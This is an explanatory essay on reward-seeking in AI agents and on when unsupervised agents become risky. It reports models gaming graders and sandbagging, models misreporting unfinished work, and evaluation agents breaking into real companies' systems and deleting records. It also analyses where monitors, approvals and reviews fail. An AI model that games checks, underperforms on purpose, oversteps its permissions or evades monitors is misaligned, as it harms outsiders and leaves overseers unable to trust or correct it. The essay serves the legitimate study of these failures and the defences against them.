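A model that games tests may have learned only a handful of tricks, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this general strategy *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one trying to help the user.

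Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader gives higher marks for one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference.

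Describing only the grader's taste would not have worked, because a model might conclude that users probably share it and adopt the style to please them. Putting the preferences in the prompt has another drawback, since a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of one training run. On coding tasks, the grader gap tended to grow as the run went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little.

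In another test, which concerned honesty, the agent promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version looks more honest than the early one in the last column only because it expected honesty to score well. An evaluation that obviously rewards honesty would have given a very misleading picture of the late version.

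The size of the gap is more informative than the rates themselves. In the early version, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because reading so much about honesty had its own effect. To check the method, the researchers also applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat, and the average gap rose from 33 points to 86. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that the gap changed far less for a second model, on which the training to cheat had been less effective.

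The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect when it repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did find that an Olmo 3 model gamed tasks more after this training. Together, the two results suggest that a model can learn to cheat more without learning to consider what the grader will reward.

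### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, proposes a way to measure what makes a trait spread during training. The framework splits the change in how common a trait is into the separate training pressures behind it. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

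Suppose a model usually works honestly, but uses a trick specific to the task in 5% of attempts and reasons about what will pass the grader in 0.1%. If the trick and the reasoning each pass twice as often as honest work, each round of training doubles the odds of each relative to honest work. After 12 rounds on one kind of task, the model uses the trick in 98% of attempts and the reasoning in 2%.

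When the same 12 rounds are spread over 12 kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only one round of training. The reasoning works on every task, so it gets all 12 rounds and ends up in about 80% of attempts. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

Variety in training environments favours both reward-seeking and trying to do what the user wants over narrow tricks, because both work in many environments. Reward-seeking passes more often in the example only because the checks are flawed. Developers who add new kinds of practice task without improving the checks may therefore replace many small bad habits with a single general one.

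### What carries over into use

A user's inbox usually has no grader, so an agent's behaviour there depends on what it learned to pursue in training. Højmark and colleagues cite the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in such cases. They trained agents on over 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that conspicuous features of the training tasks shaped what the agents later pursued.

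A coding agent could likewise have learned to skip difficult tests, which would do damage only where there are tests. If it has instead learned to satisfy whatever seems to be judging it, it may treat the user's test suite or a reviewer as the grader. Its behavior is harder to predict when nothing seems to be judging it, because training rewarded it only for satisfying a judge.

Supervised learning can also teach a model a bad proxy. Rogero describes a system trained on labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia. It learned to recognise which hospital took the image, because some hospitals had more cases, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

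#### From cheating to sabotage

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks like those Anthropic uses in practice. According to Rogero, learning to cheat drastically increased other misbehaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring, and sabotage of safety research. Further training on people's preferences removed the misbehaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

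That last result matters for agents because a developer who tested the model by chatting with it could conclude that the problem was gone. The study shows that cheating can spread in this way, but how often it does so in ordinary training depends on how much cheating the checks let through.

### Do agents know they are cheating?

Some cheating may be an honest mistake about what the user wants. If an agent is told to make a program run faster and finds a file of ready-made results next to the data, using the file could seem sensible. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often as ordinary efficiency. One agent, whose instructions didn't rule it out, reasoned that checking a metadata folder would be quicker than scanning hundreds of megabytes of logs.

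If misunderstanding were the whole explanation, a clear instruction should end the cheating. METR tried this in 2025 with several additions to the same task, and Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

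These models are now old, and differences of ten points may be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to working. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success when they told models not to exploit a specific feature of the task, or gave them a way to withdraw from a task they couldn't do. Each measure reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that misunderstanding explains some but not all of the cheating.

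In a few cases, it is hard to believe that the model misunderstood. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers wanted honesty, but still broke its promise.

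A stated justification is also weak evidence that the model wasn't trying to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthens both the reasoning and the actions in a successful run, so a model could learn to describe shortcuts as efficient because runs with that reasoning passed. Anyone who looked for cheating only in the reasoning would also miss the 28% of exploits that had no justification.

### Scoring the steps

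If a single score at the end teaches shortcuts, developers could score each step instead. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two methods on school maths problems in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). Scoring only the final answer produced about as many right answers as scoring each step, but more of them rested on faulty reasoning. Scoring each step could penalise an agent for editing the test at step 150, even though the run passed.

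Every step needs a judge, though, and on long runs the judge will usually be another model, which is itself a check the agent can learn to satisfy. Scoring the agent's written reasoning is especially risky. Rogero reports that when developers include a reasoning monitor's output in the training score, models can learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step t with everything that follows,

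rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T,

where rₜ is the score earned at step t. MONA credits it with rₜ + aₜ, where aₜ is an overseer's rating of how good the step looks as part of a plan. Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes a program that has to pass them. Ordinary training teaches it to write easy tests, because they lead to a pass later. Under MONA, an easy test gains nothing from the later pass, and the overseer can mark it down.

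In the paper's experiments, ordinary training produced tricks of this kind and MONA prevented them. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world was supposed to push a single box into a hole, after which a camera would stop it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while with MONA it pushed in one.

These tasks were far shorter than a run of hundreds of tool calls. MONA also doesn't prevent a shortcut that fits within one step, such as copying an answer file. And an agent trained this way won't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer can't recognise its value in advance, so some of the safety comes with worse performance.

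### Making shortcuts harder

Developers can also remove the shortcuts from the tasks. Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what agents could read, randomised intermediate results and verified each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% of cases to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. So the agents could do most of this work without the shortcuts.

Thaman hardened the tasks for models that had already finished training, so the result shows that hardening stops agents from using a shortcut, but not that it removes their tendency to look for one. Hardening tasks during training should at least keep shortcuts from spreading, provided it catches enough of them. Rogero cites work by the Qwen team in which monitoring for known kinds of cheating during training and penalising them reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Thaman expects diminishing returns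 as models find subtler exploits.

Some scores are also harder to game than others. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or for finding behaviour they had planted, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on a judge's choice of the better of two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing to find, so that training penalized false alarms. With both changes, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their overall measure.

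### Telling the model that shortcuts are allowed

In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on the task. A model that special-cases the tests is then following its instructions, so training rewards obedience as well as the special-casing. Without that instruction, the same behavior teaches the model that going against what the developers want earns reward.

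In Anthropic's study, the model still learned to cheat, but this led to much less of the wider misbehaviour. The practice runs can contain the same actions whether or not the model thinks cheating is allowed, so that belief seems to affect what it learns from them. This gives some support to the view that an agent's understanding of the task matters, even if misunderstanding doesn't explain most cheating. The method also helps developers, who can see where their tests are weak when a model cheats openly.

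Nobody yet understands well why inoculation works, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one defence among several. The model can still take the shortcuts, so inoculation relies on it not taking them without permission. Højmark and colleagues note that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) later found that inoculation can still leave unwanted behaviour in other situations.

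## When running agents without supervision becomes risky

When nobody checks an agent's actions until it has finished, the damage from a bad proxy depends heavily on what the agent can access and how long it can run. An agent that has learned to push past obstacles does little harm if it can only move messages between folders, but it could destroy customer records if it has the password to a company's database.

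Over many runs, the expected damage is roughly

N × p × (1 − d) × L,

where N is the number of runs, p is the chance that a run goes seriously wrong, d is the chance that someone stops it in time, and L is the loss if nobody does. Impossible tasks, long time budgets and weak checks raise p. Broad permissions and irreversible actions raise L. When agents produce work faster than people can review it, d falls. Because the factors multiply, halving p, 1 − d and L cuts the expected damage to an eighth.

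### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs.

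All seven were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a made-up company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. A configuration error had given the models internet access, though the prompts told them they had none. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed the error. The prompts also didn't say which computers were off limits.

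In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes what happened in each case. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | Situation | Action against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Could not find the flag on its assigned target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name, copied user data and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Wanted the fictional company to install its code | Published malicious code in a public software registry, then entered the database of a company that had installed it |
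| Internal research model | The test had shut down its target | Broke into unrelated companies' systems |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Had accidentally made its target unreachable | Broke into an outsider's computer and read someone's personal information |

The testers wanted to know how well the models could attack the computers in the exercise, and they used finding the flag as a proxy for that. They would have learned nothing about it from a flag found on someone else's computer. The models pursued only the exercise they had been given, and that narrow focus was part of the problem.

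#### Explaining away the evidence

At first, Anthropic called these incidents closer to a failure of its test setup than of the models, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have relied so much on the models' stated beliefs. It now also identifies two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

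The strongest evidence comes from Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model reasoned that publishing its code on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers later showed fresh copies of the model the results of the run's tool calls, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the systems were real about 1% of the time.

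The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the code, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 that share had fallen to about 15%, and after the first context compaction it was close to zero, even though the evidence that the systems were real had kept growing.

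Finally, the researchers edited the record just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code as planned. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish.

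These replays cover only a few turns each, and another model graded most of the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has given METR access for an independent review. The main comparison, between the same model with and without its own history, doesn't depend much on how strict the grader was.

Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the phrase "going rogue", who objected that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The critic is partly right, because the prompts asked for an attack, set no limits and contained a false statement about the internet. When the researchers replayed Opus 4.7's run with an added operator's note saying that access was prohibited, the model left the real company alone every time. But Mythos 5 had worked out for itself that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, so missing instructions can't fully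 explain what it did.

### What turns a failure into harm

#### A task with no solution

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target without success before it found the real company. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 turned to outsiders after their targets became unreachable.

When a task is impossible, an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Suppose honest work passes in 40% of runs and a forbidden route passes in 1%. Then about one pass in 41 is illegitimate. If honest work can never pass, every pass is illegitimate, and an agent that keeps looking for a solution will find only forbidden ones.

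The early Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work because of another configuration error. The model then looked for other permitted ways to reach its target, and when those failed, it began exploring beyond the exercise. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. When the researchers replayed the internal model's run and offered it a penalty-free way to quit, it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When they started the replay later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

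Telling an agent to say when it can't complete a task takes little effort and works best before the agent has committed to an alternative. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also asks outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it. Users can rarely confirm that an everyday task is possible, but they can tell an agent looking for a lost contract to report back if it isn't in the mailbox.

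#### Many hours to keep trying

In each of the three runs that Anthropic describes in most detail, a limit of 700 actions would have stopped the model before it broke into anyone's systems, though this is clear only in hindsight. Mythos 5 had reached the internet by action 30, so the limit would not have prevented everything it did wrong. The limit would also have stopped much legitimate work that needs more actions.

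More time also gives an agent more chances to reconsider. The internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance of stopping, 57% of such runs would still be going after 100 actions and 6% after 500. If whatever kept the agent going through one set of ten actions also kept it going through the next, some runs would never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

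#### Broad permissions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

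A list of prohibitions doesn't cover harmful actions its author forgot to include. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, and the form accepts invented answers.

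The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server or accessed data that required payment. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. None of them required a cyberattack exercise, so agents can exceed their authority on real websites even without a broken test of hacking ability.

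A capable agent may be able to do more in practice than its owner's written permissions allow. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had isolated its models, but the isolation had a flaw that nobody knew about.

#### Actions that nobody can undo

Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account in the live database of a company that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic could reset its own test environment, but it could not restore another company's records. When questioned late in a replay, the model said that it had probably deleted a real record and should have stopped earlier.

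Backups don't help with every kind of loss. The company could restore the deleted account from a backup if it had one. But the model had also copied users' email addresses and chat histories, and restoring a database doesn't make copied data private again. The registry removed Mythos 5's malicious code within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. If the package had been different or had stayed up for another hour, ordinary users could have run the code too.

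#### Checks that reward the wrong thing

Weak checks during training can lead an agent to cause harm in later runs. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice environments that the company's monitoring or reviews had found to be open to cheating. In simulated tests afterwards, the model broke out of its environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its score. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models took actions nearly as extreme. Another model made up the result of each tool call, so the tests show the trained model's willingness to act this way more than its ability to succeed.

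Such environments exist because checks are hard to write. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also filled its answers with caveats because a score meant to encourage honesty rewarded them.

#### Work that outpaces its reviewers

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones for human reviewers, who sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. When Anthropic froze all changes for about a month to catch up, it found problems in over 10% of the environments it was using.

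Anthropic reviewed test runs even less thoroughly. Apart from some high-risk tests, it generally ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. The early Opus 4.6 incident happened in January but only came to light in August. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed anything themselves.

The false tip also went unnoticed for a long time. The model sent it on July 18, and the police first heard of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Luckily, the tip site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, but that protection came from the police rather than the agent. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

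### The arithmetic of scale

A failure too rare for any single user to worry about can still happen every day. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails seriously and a company's agents make a million runs a day, which means 100 serious failures a day. If staff review a random 1% of the runs, they will find an average of one serious failure a day, and on about 37% of days (0.99¹⁰⁰) they will find none.

Reviewing even that sample of 10,000 runs takes about 830 hours at five minutes a run, or more than 100 eight-hour workdays. Reviewers also see the failures only after they have happened.

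Choosing which runs to review works better than sampling at random. Suppose an automated monitor flags 1% of runs and catches 80 of the 100 failures. Staff who read every flagged run find 80 failures a day for the same effort. But 9,920 of the 10,000 flags are false alarms, so a reviewer sees 124 harmless runs for each harmful one. This may be partly why reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings, though Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms they received.

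Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind for its wider review of 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude read those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The original search of 141,006 runs had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of records, so even a large review can miss incidents in runs it leaves out.

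Small trials can't rule out rare failures either. A team that tests an agent 1,000 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. If it sees no failures, it can use a standard rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 divided by the number of runs, or 0.3% in this case. That would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day at a million runs a day.

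### Why copies fail together

The 100 failures a day is an average. Most days would be close to it if runs failed independently, but a million runs may all use one model, which tends to make the same mistake in the same situation. All four Opus 4.7 runs, for example, mistook the same real company for their target, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the error.

Let each of n runs fail with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two runs. The number of failures K has an average of np, whatever ρ is, but its variance is

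Var(K) = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a million runs, even a tiny correlation matters, because ρ is multiplied by almost a million. The table uses the same illustrative failure rate as before.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of daily failures | A pattern that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | About 100 failures every day |
| 0.0001 | 100 | None on half of days, 200 on the rest |
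| 0.001 | 316 | None on ten days out of 11, then 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | None on 100 days out of 101, then 10,100 |

In the third pattern, about half of all weeks contain no failures, so a good week is weak evidence that the next will be good. A bad day might come from a model update, a change to a widely used website, or an error in a shared harness. All seven of Anthropic's runs took place in environments built by the same partner. Losses that happen together are also harder to handle, since a support team that can fix 100 accounts a day can't fix 10,100 in one day.

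Correlation weakens review too. If two reviewers each miss a fraction m of failures, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a given failure with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m).

Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of problems will both miss 1% of them. If their misses are correlated at 0.5, they will both miss 5.5%. This is a reason not to rely on a model to review copies of itself, or on two reviewers who read the same misleading account of a run.

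### Approving one action at a time

The user could instead approve each action before the agent takes it. This works when a single action is clearly harmful, such as emptying the inbox, but less well when the harm comes from a combination of actions. An agent might ask to move old messages into a new folder, then to exclude that folder from backups because it takes up space, then to delete files on the server that also exist in the user's mail program. A sensible user could agree to each request, but if the mail program only shows what is on the server, the user would lose the only copies of those messages.

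Mythos 5 reasoned similarly about its own steps. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite a 5% chance that its target was real, it replied that registering an account wasn't itself the harmful step. The same was true of nearly all its actions. Someone asked to approve only the registration would have needed to know the plan to see the problem.

Approval also depends on the user's attention, which declines when almost every request is harmless. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. The user will see a dangerous request about once every 20 days. Spending a minute reading each request carefully would take 50 minutes a day. If the user reads only a fifth of them carefully and approves the rest, four in five dangerous requests will get through. Approval is then an unreliable proxy for review, even though the log will show that a person approved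 every action.

Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions makes better use of their attention. A user can judge a plan to delete 600 messages, with a list of the senders, more reliably than 600 separate deletions. The harness can then let the agent carry out only that plan.

### Which safeguards help

#### Narrow permissions

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its rules for outside testers now require isolation by default and a check of the configuration before each evaluation. They also require several layers of protection, because isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

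Written limits also help, but their wording matters. Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the agent finds that it does have access. If it was only told that it has no access, it has to guess why it does. In that situation, Mythos 5 concluded that the real internet must be fake.

A written limit, unlike one the harness enforces, can also become less effective within a few turns. The researchers inserted a reminder into Mythos 5's run that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% after one more turn of its own activity, and in 40% after three turns.

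A tightly restricted agent can do less. If it can't send email, for example, it can't answer the user's messages. The user and the agent can often split the work, so that the agent reads the whole inbox and drafts replies but can't send anything, and the user sends the drafts.

#### Reversible actions

An action is reversible only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. Many mail services empty the trash after 30 days. The police learned of the false tip after 81 days. If an agent moved messages to the trash by mistake and no one noticed for that long, those services would already have deleted them permanently.

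The harness could instead hold actions that affect outsiders, such as outgoing messages, forms and deletions, in a queue for a day and show the user a short list of them each evening. The false tip would have looked strange on such a list. The queue also delays useful work, and it doesn't protect anyone if the user stops reading the list.

#### Staged autonomy

A user can start by letting an agent only make suggestions, then allow reversible actions, and allow irreversible ones once it has a good record. But by the 3/n rule, it takes 30,000 runs without a serious failure to be confident that such failures occur less than once in 10,000 runs, and more if the runs resemble one another.

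The record must also cover the conditions that cause trouble. Anthropic tested its models extensively before release but got no warning of problems this severe, partly because no test combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The small inbox in the OpenClaw case had the same weakness as a test. A good trial would include a missing file, a denied permission and an impossible task, and would check whether the agent stops and reports the problem.

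Anthropic has since built such tests. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would act in a real one. A new model also needs a new trial, since the old model's record is little help in predicting the new one's mistakes.

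#### Review of whole runs

Someone who sees the whole run can notice a harmful combination of steps that each looked harmless, but the review has to happen during the run to prevent harm. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents through several kinds of monitor and found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, catch such behaviour reliably. The filters against cyberattacks in one of its released models would have stopped all three incidents, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two. These results are encouraging, but they make the monitors look better than they are, because Anthropic already knew what it was looking for.

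A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted their reasoning that the environment was simulated. Reviewers should therefore start from what the agent did and whom it affected, and treat its explanations as claims to verify. The agent must also be unable to alter or delete the record of its actions. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but Fortune reports that agents in the UK institute's tests deleted traces of what they had done.

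A reviewer can also interrupt the run with a question. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of replays that it had permission to attack the real company. When asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a live system, it said every time that it had none. Questions had much less effect on Mythos 5. When the researchers asked why it was continuing after it had said there was some chance of real harm, it stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time and retracted that statement 56% of the time.

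### The case for leaving agents alone

Most runs do no serious harm. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, even though models could have obtained internet access in all of these runs and were practising attacks in many. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Anthropic considers incidents like the four break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and released models have extra safeguards.

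These rates are reassuring only for similar conditions. In the UK institute's tests, with internet access deliberately enabled, the same kind of search found trouble in about one run in five. The rates also leave out any trouble the monitor didn't detect. But a user who asks an agent to sort newsletters into folders, with no ability to delete or send anything, has little reason to watch it work.

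Several of the incidents began with human mistakes. People left the internet connected, misconfigured the exit command and dismissed correct warnings. A fair comparison would give a person and an agent the same job and permissions, then count the errors of both. A tired employee might also delete the wrong account, but probably wouldn't do it in four places at once or keep trying to break in for 30 hours.

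Supervision also takes time and staff. Anthropic's month-long freeze delayed changes to its training, and the company paused higher-risk training for several weeks after the July incidents. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features for a time. Few of its customers could spare the time and staff to do anything similar.

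The test for whether an agent should ask a question also works for reviews. Reviewing a run pays if

p × d × L > c,

where c is the cost of the review. Suppose, again for illustration, that one run in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, a review catches 80% of these in time, and each review takes five minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour, or $5. Reviewing every run then pays only if a serious failure would cost more than $62,500. That excludes most inboxes and includes many company databases. If an automated monitor picks out 1% of runs for people to read and they still catch 80% of failures, the average cost falls to five cents a run, plus the cost of the monitor. Review then pays for any loss above about $625.

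The formula assumes the user bears the loss. In the documented cases, the loss fell mostly on others: a company whose name resembled a fictional one, security firms that installed a new package, and police officers whose website had a form. They had no say in how closely anyone supervised the agents, and a user who counts only their own losses will supervise too little.

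## Where the failures concentrate

Few users can review every run, so it helps to know which runs are most likely to go wrong. Tests can measure this under known conditions, but only on tasks the testers chose. Users' complaints come from real work, but only from people who noticed a problem and reported it. Catalogues of incidents describe serious cases in detail but leave out the runs that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

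### Long tasks and difficult tasks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines agents inside AI companies. METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' raw reasoning. The companies told METR how they used and monitored their agents.

In this assessment, METR found that agents routinely deceive or overreach on hard tasks. It also found that agents had cheated in some runs that seemed to succeed on long tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

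According to METR's report, as quoted by Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, one of the highest rates in the report. It often went to elaborate lengths to try to steal the grading material. In MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code, a task that can take a person weeks.

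These tasks are both long and difficult, so the figure doesn't show which of the two matters. Difficulty seems the more likely cause, since an agent can complete many easy steps honestly. Thaman's benchmark and SpecBench don't isolate the effect of length either, because their longer tasks also gave agents less chance to check their work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw its starkest case in a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made unsolvable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation system, which set off a security alert.

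Some figures exaggerate the effect of difficulty because they measure cheating as a share of successful runs. Suppose an agent passes by cheating in 4% of runs, whatever the task. If it also passes honestly in 76% of runs on short tasks, cheating accounts for 5% of its passes. If it passes honestly in only 6% of runs on long tasks, that share rises to 40%, although the agent cheats no more often. The MirrorCode figure avoids this problem because it counts failed attempts too.

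#### METR's catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scored each for overreach and deception, and 25 involved both. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case.

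The 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how often agents cheat and then cover it up. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. An agent that cheats and covers it up is more interesting than one that only cheats, so this selection probably raised the share of cases with both. Claude Opus 4.7 also did some of the scoring, even though seven of the cases come from the safety report that Anthropic published with that model.

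### Work that is hard to check

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes leaving agents to work alone on large, difficult projects, many of which had no automated test. The agents often stopped early and said they had finished. They tended to skip the parts they were most likely to get wrong, then wrote long lists of what they had done that didn't make the gaps clear. For example, in a small project to reproduce a published experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without saying so.

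Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*. He suspects it comes from training on hard-to-check tasks, where graders rewarded work that looked good. He doesn't think the agents were following a deliberate plan. If he is right, the agents' proxy is how good their work looks to whoever reads it.

Asking a second agent to review the work helped in simple cases. But agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews. Some reviewers believed the write-ups even though Greenblatt had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a high review score could be a poor sign of progress. Someone who ran the project five times and kept the best-reviewed version might therefore keep one in which the agent had cheated.

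This is one person's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. Greenblatt says his use is unusual, and that he would expect far fewer problems when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard, relative to the models' ability, as his were. He was much less hopeful about work on which human experts often disagree.

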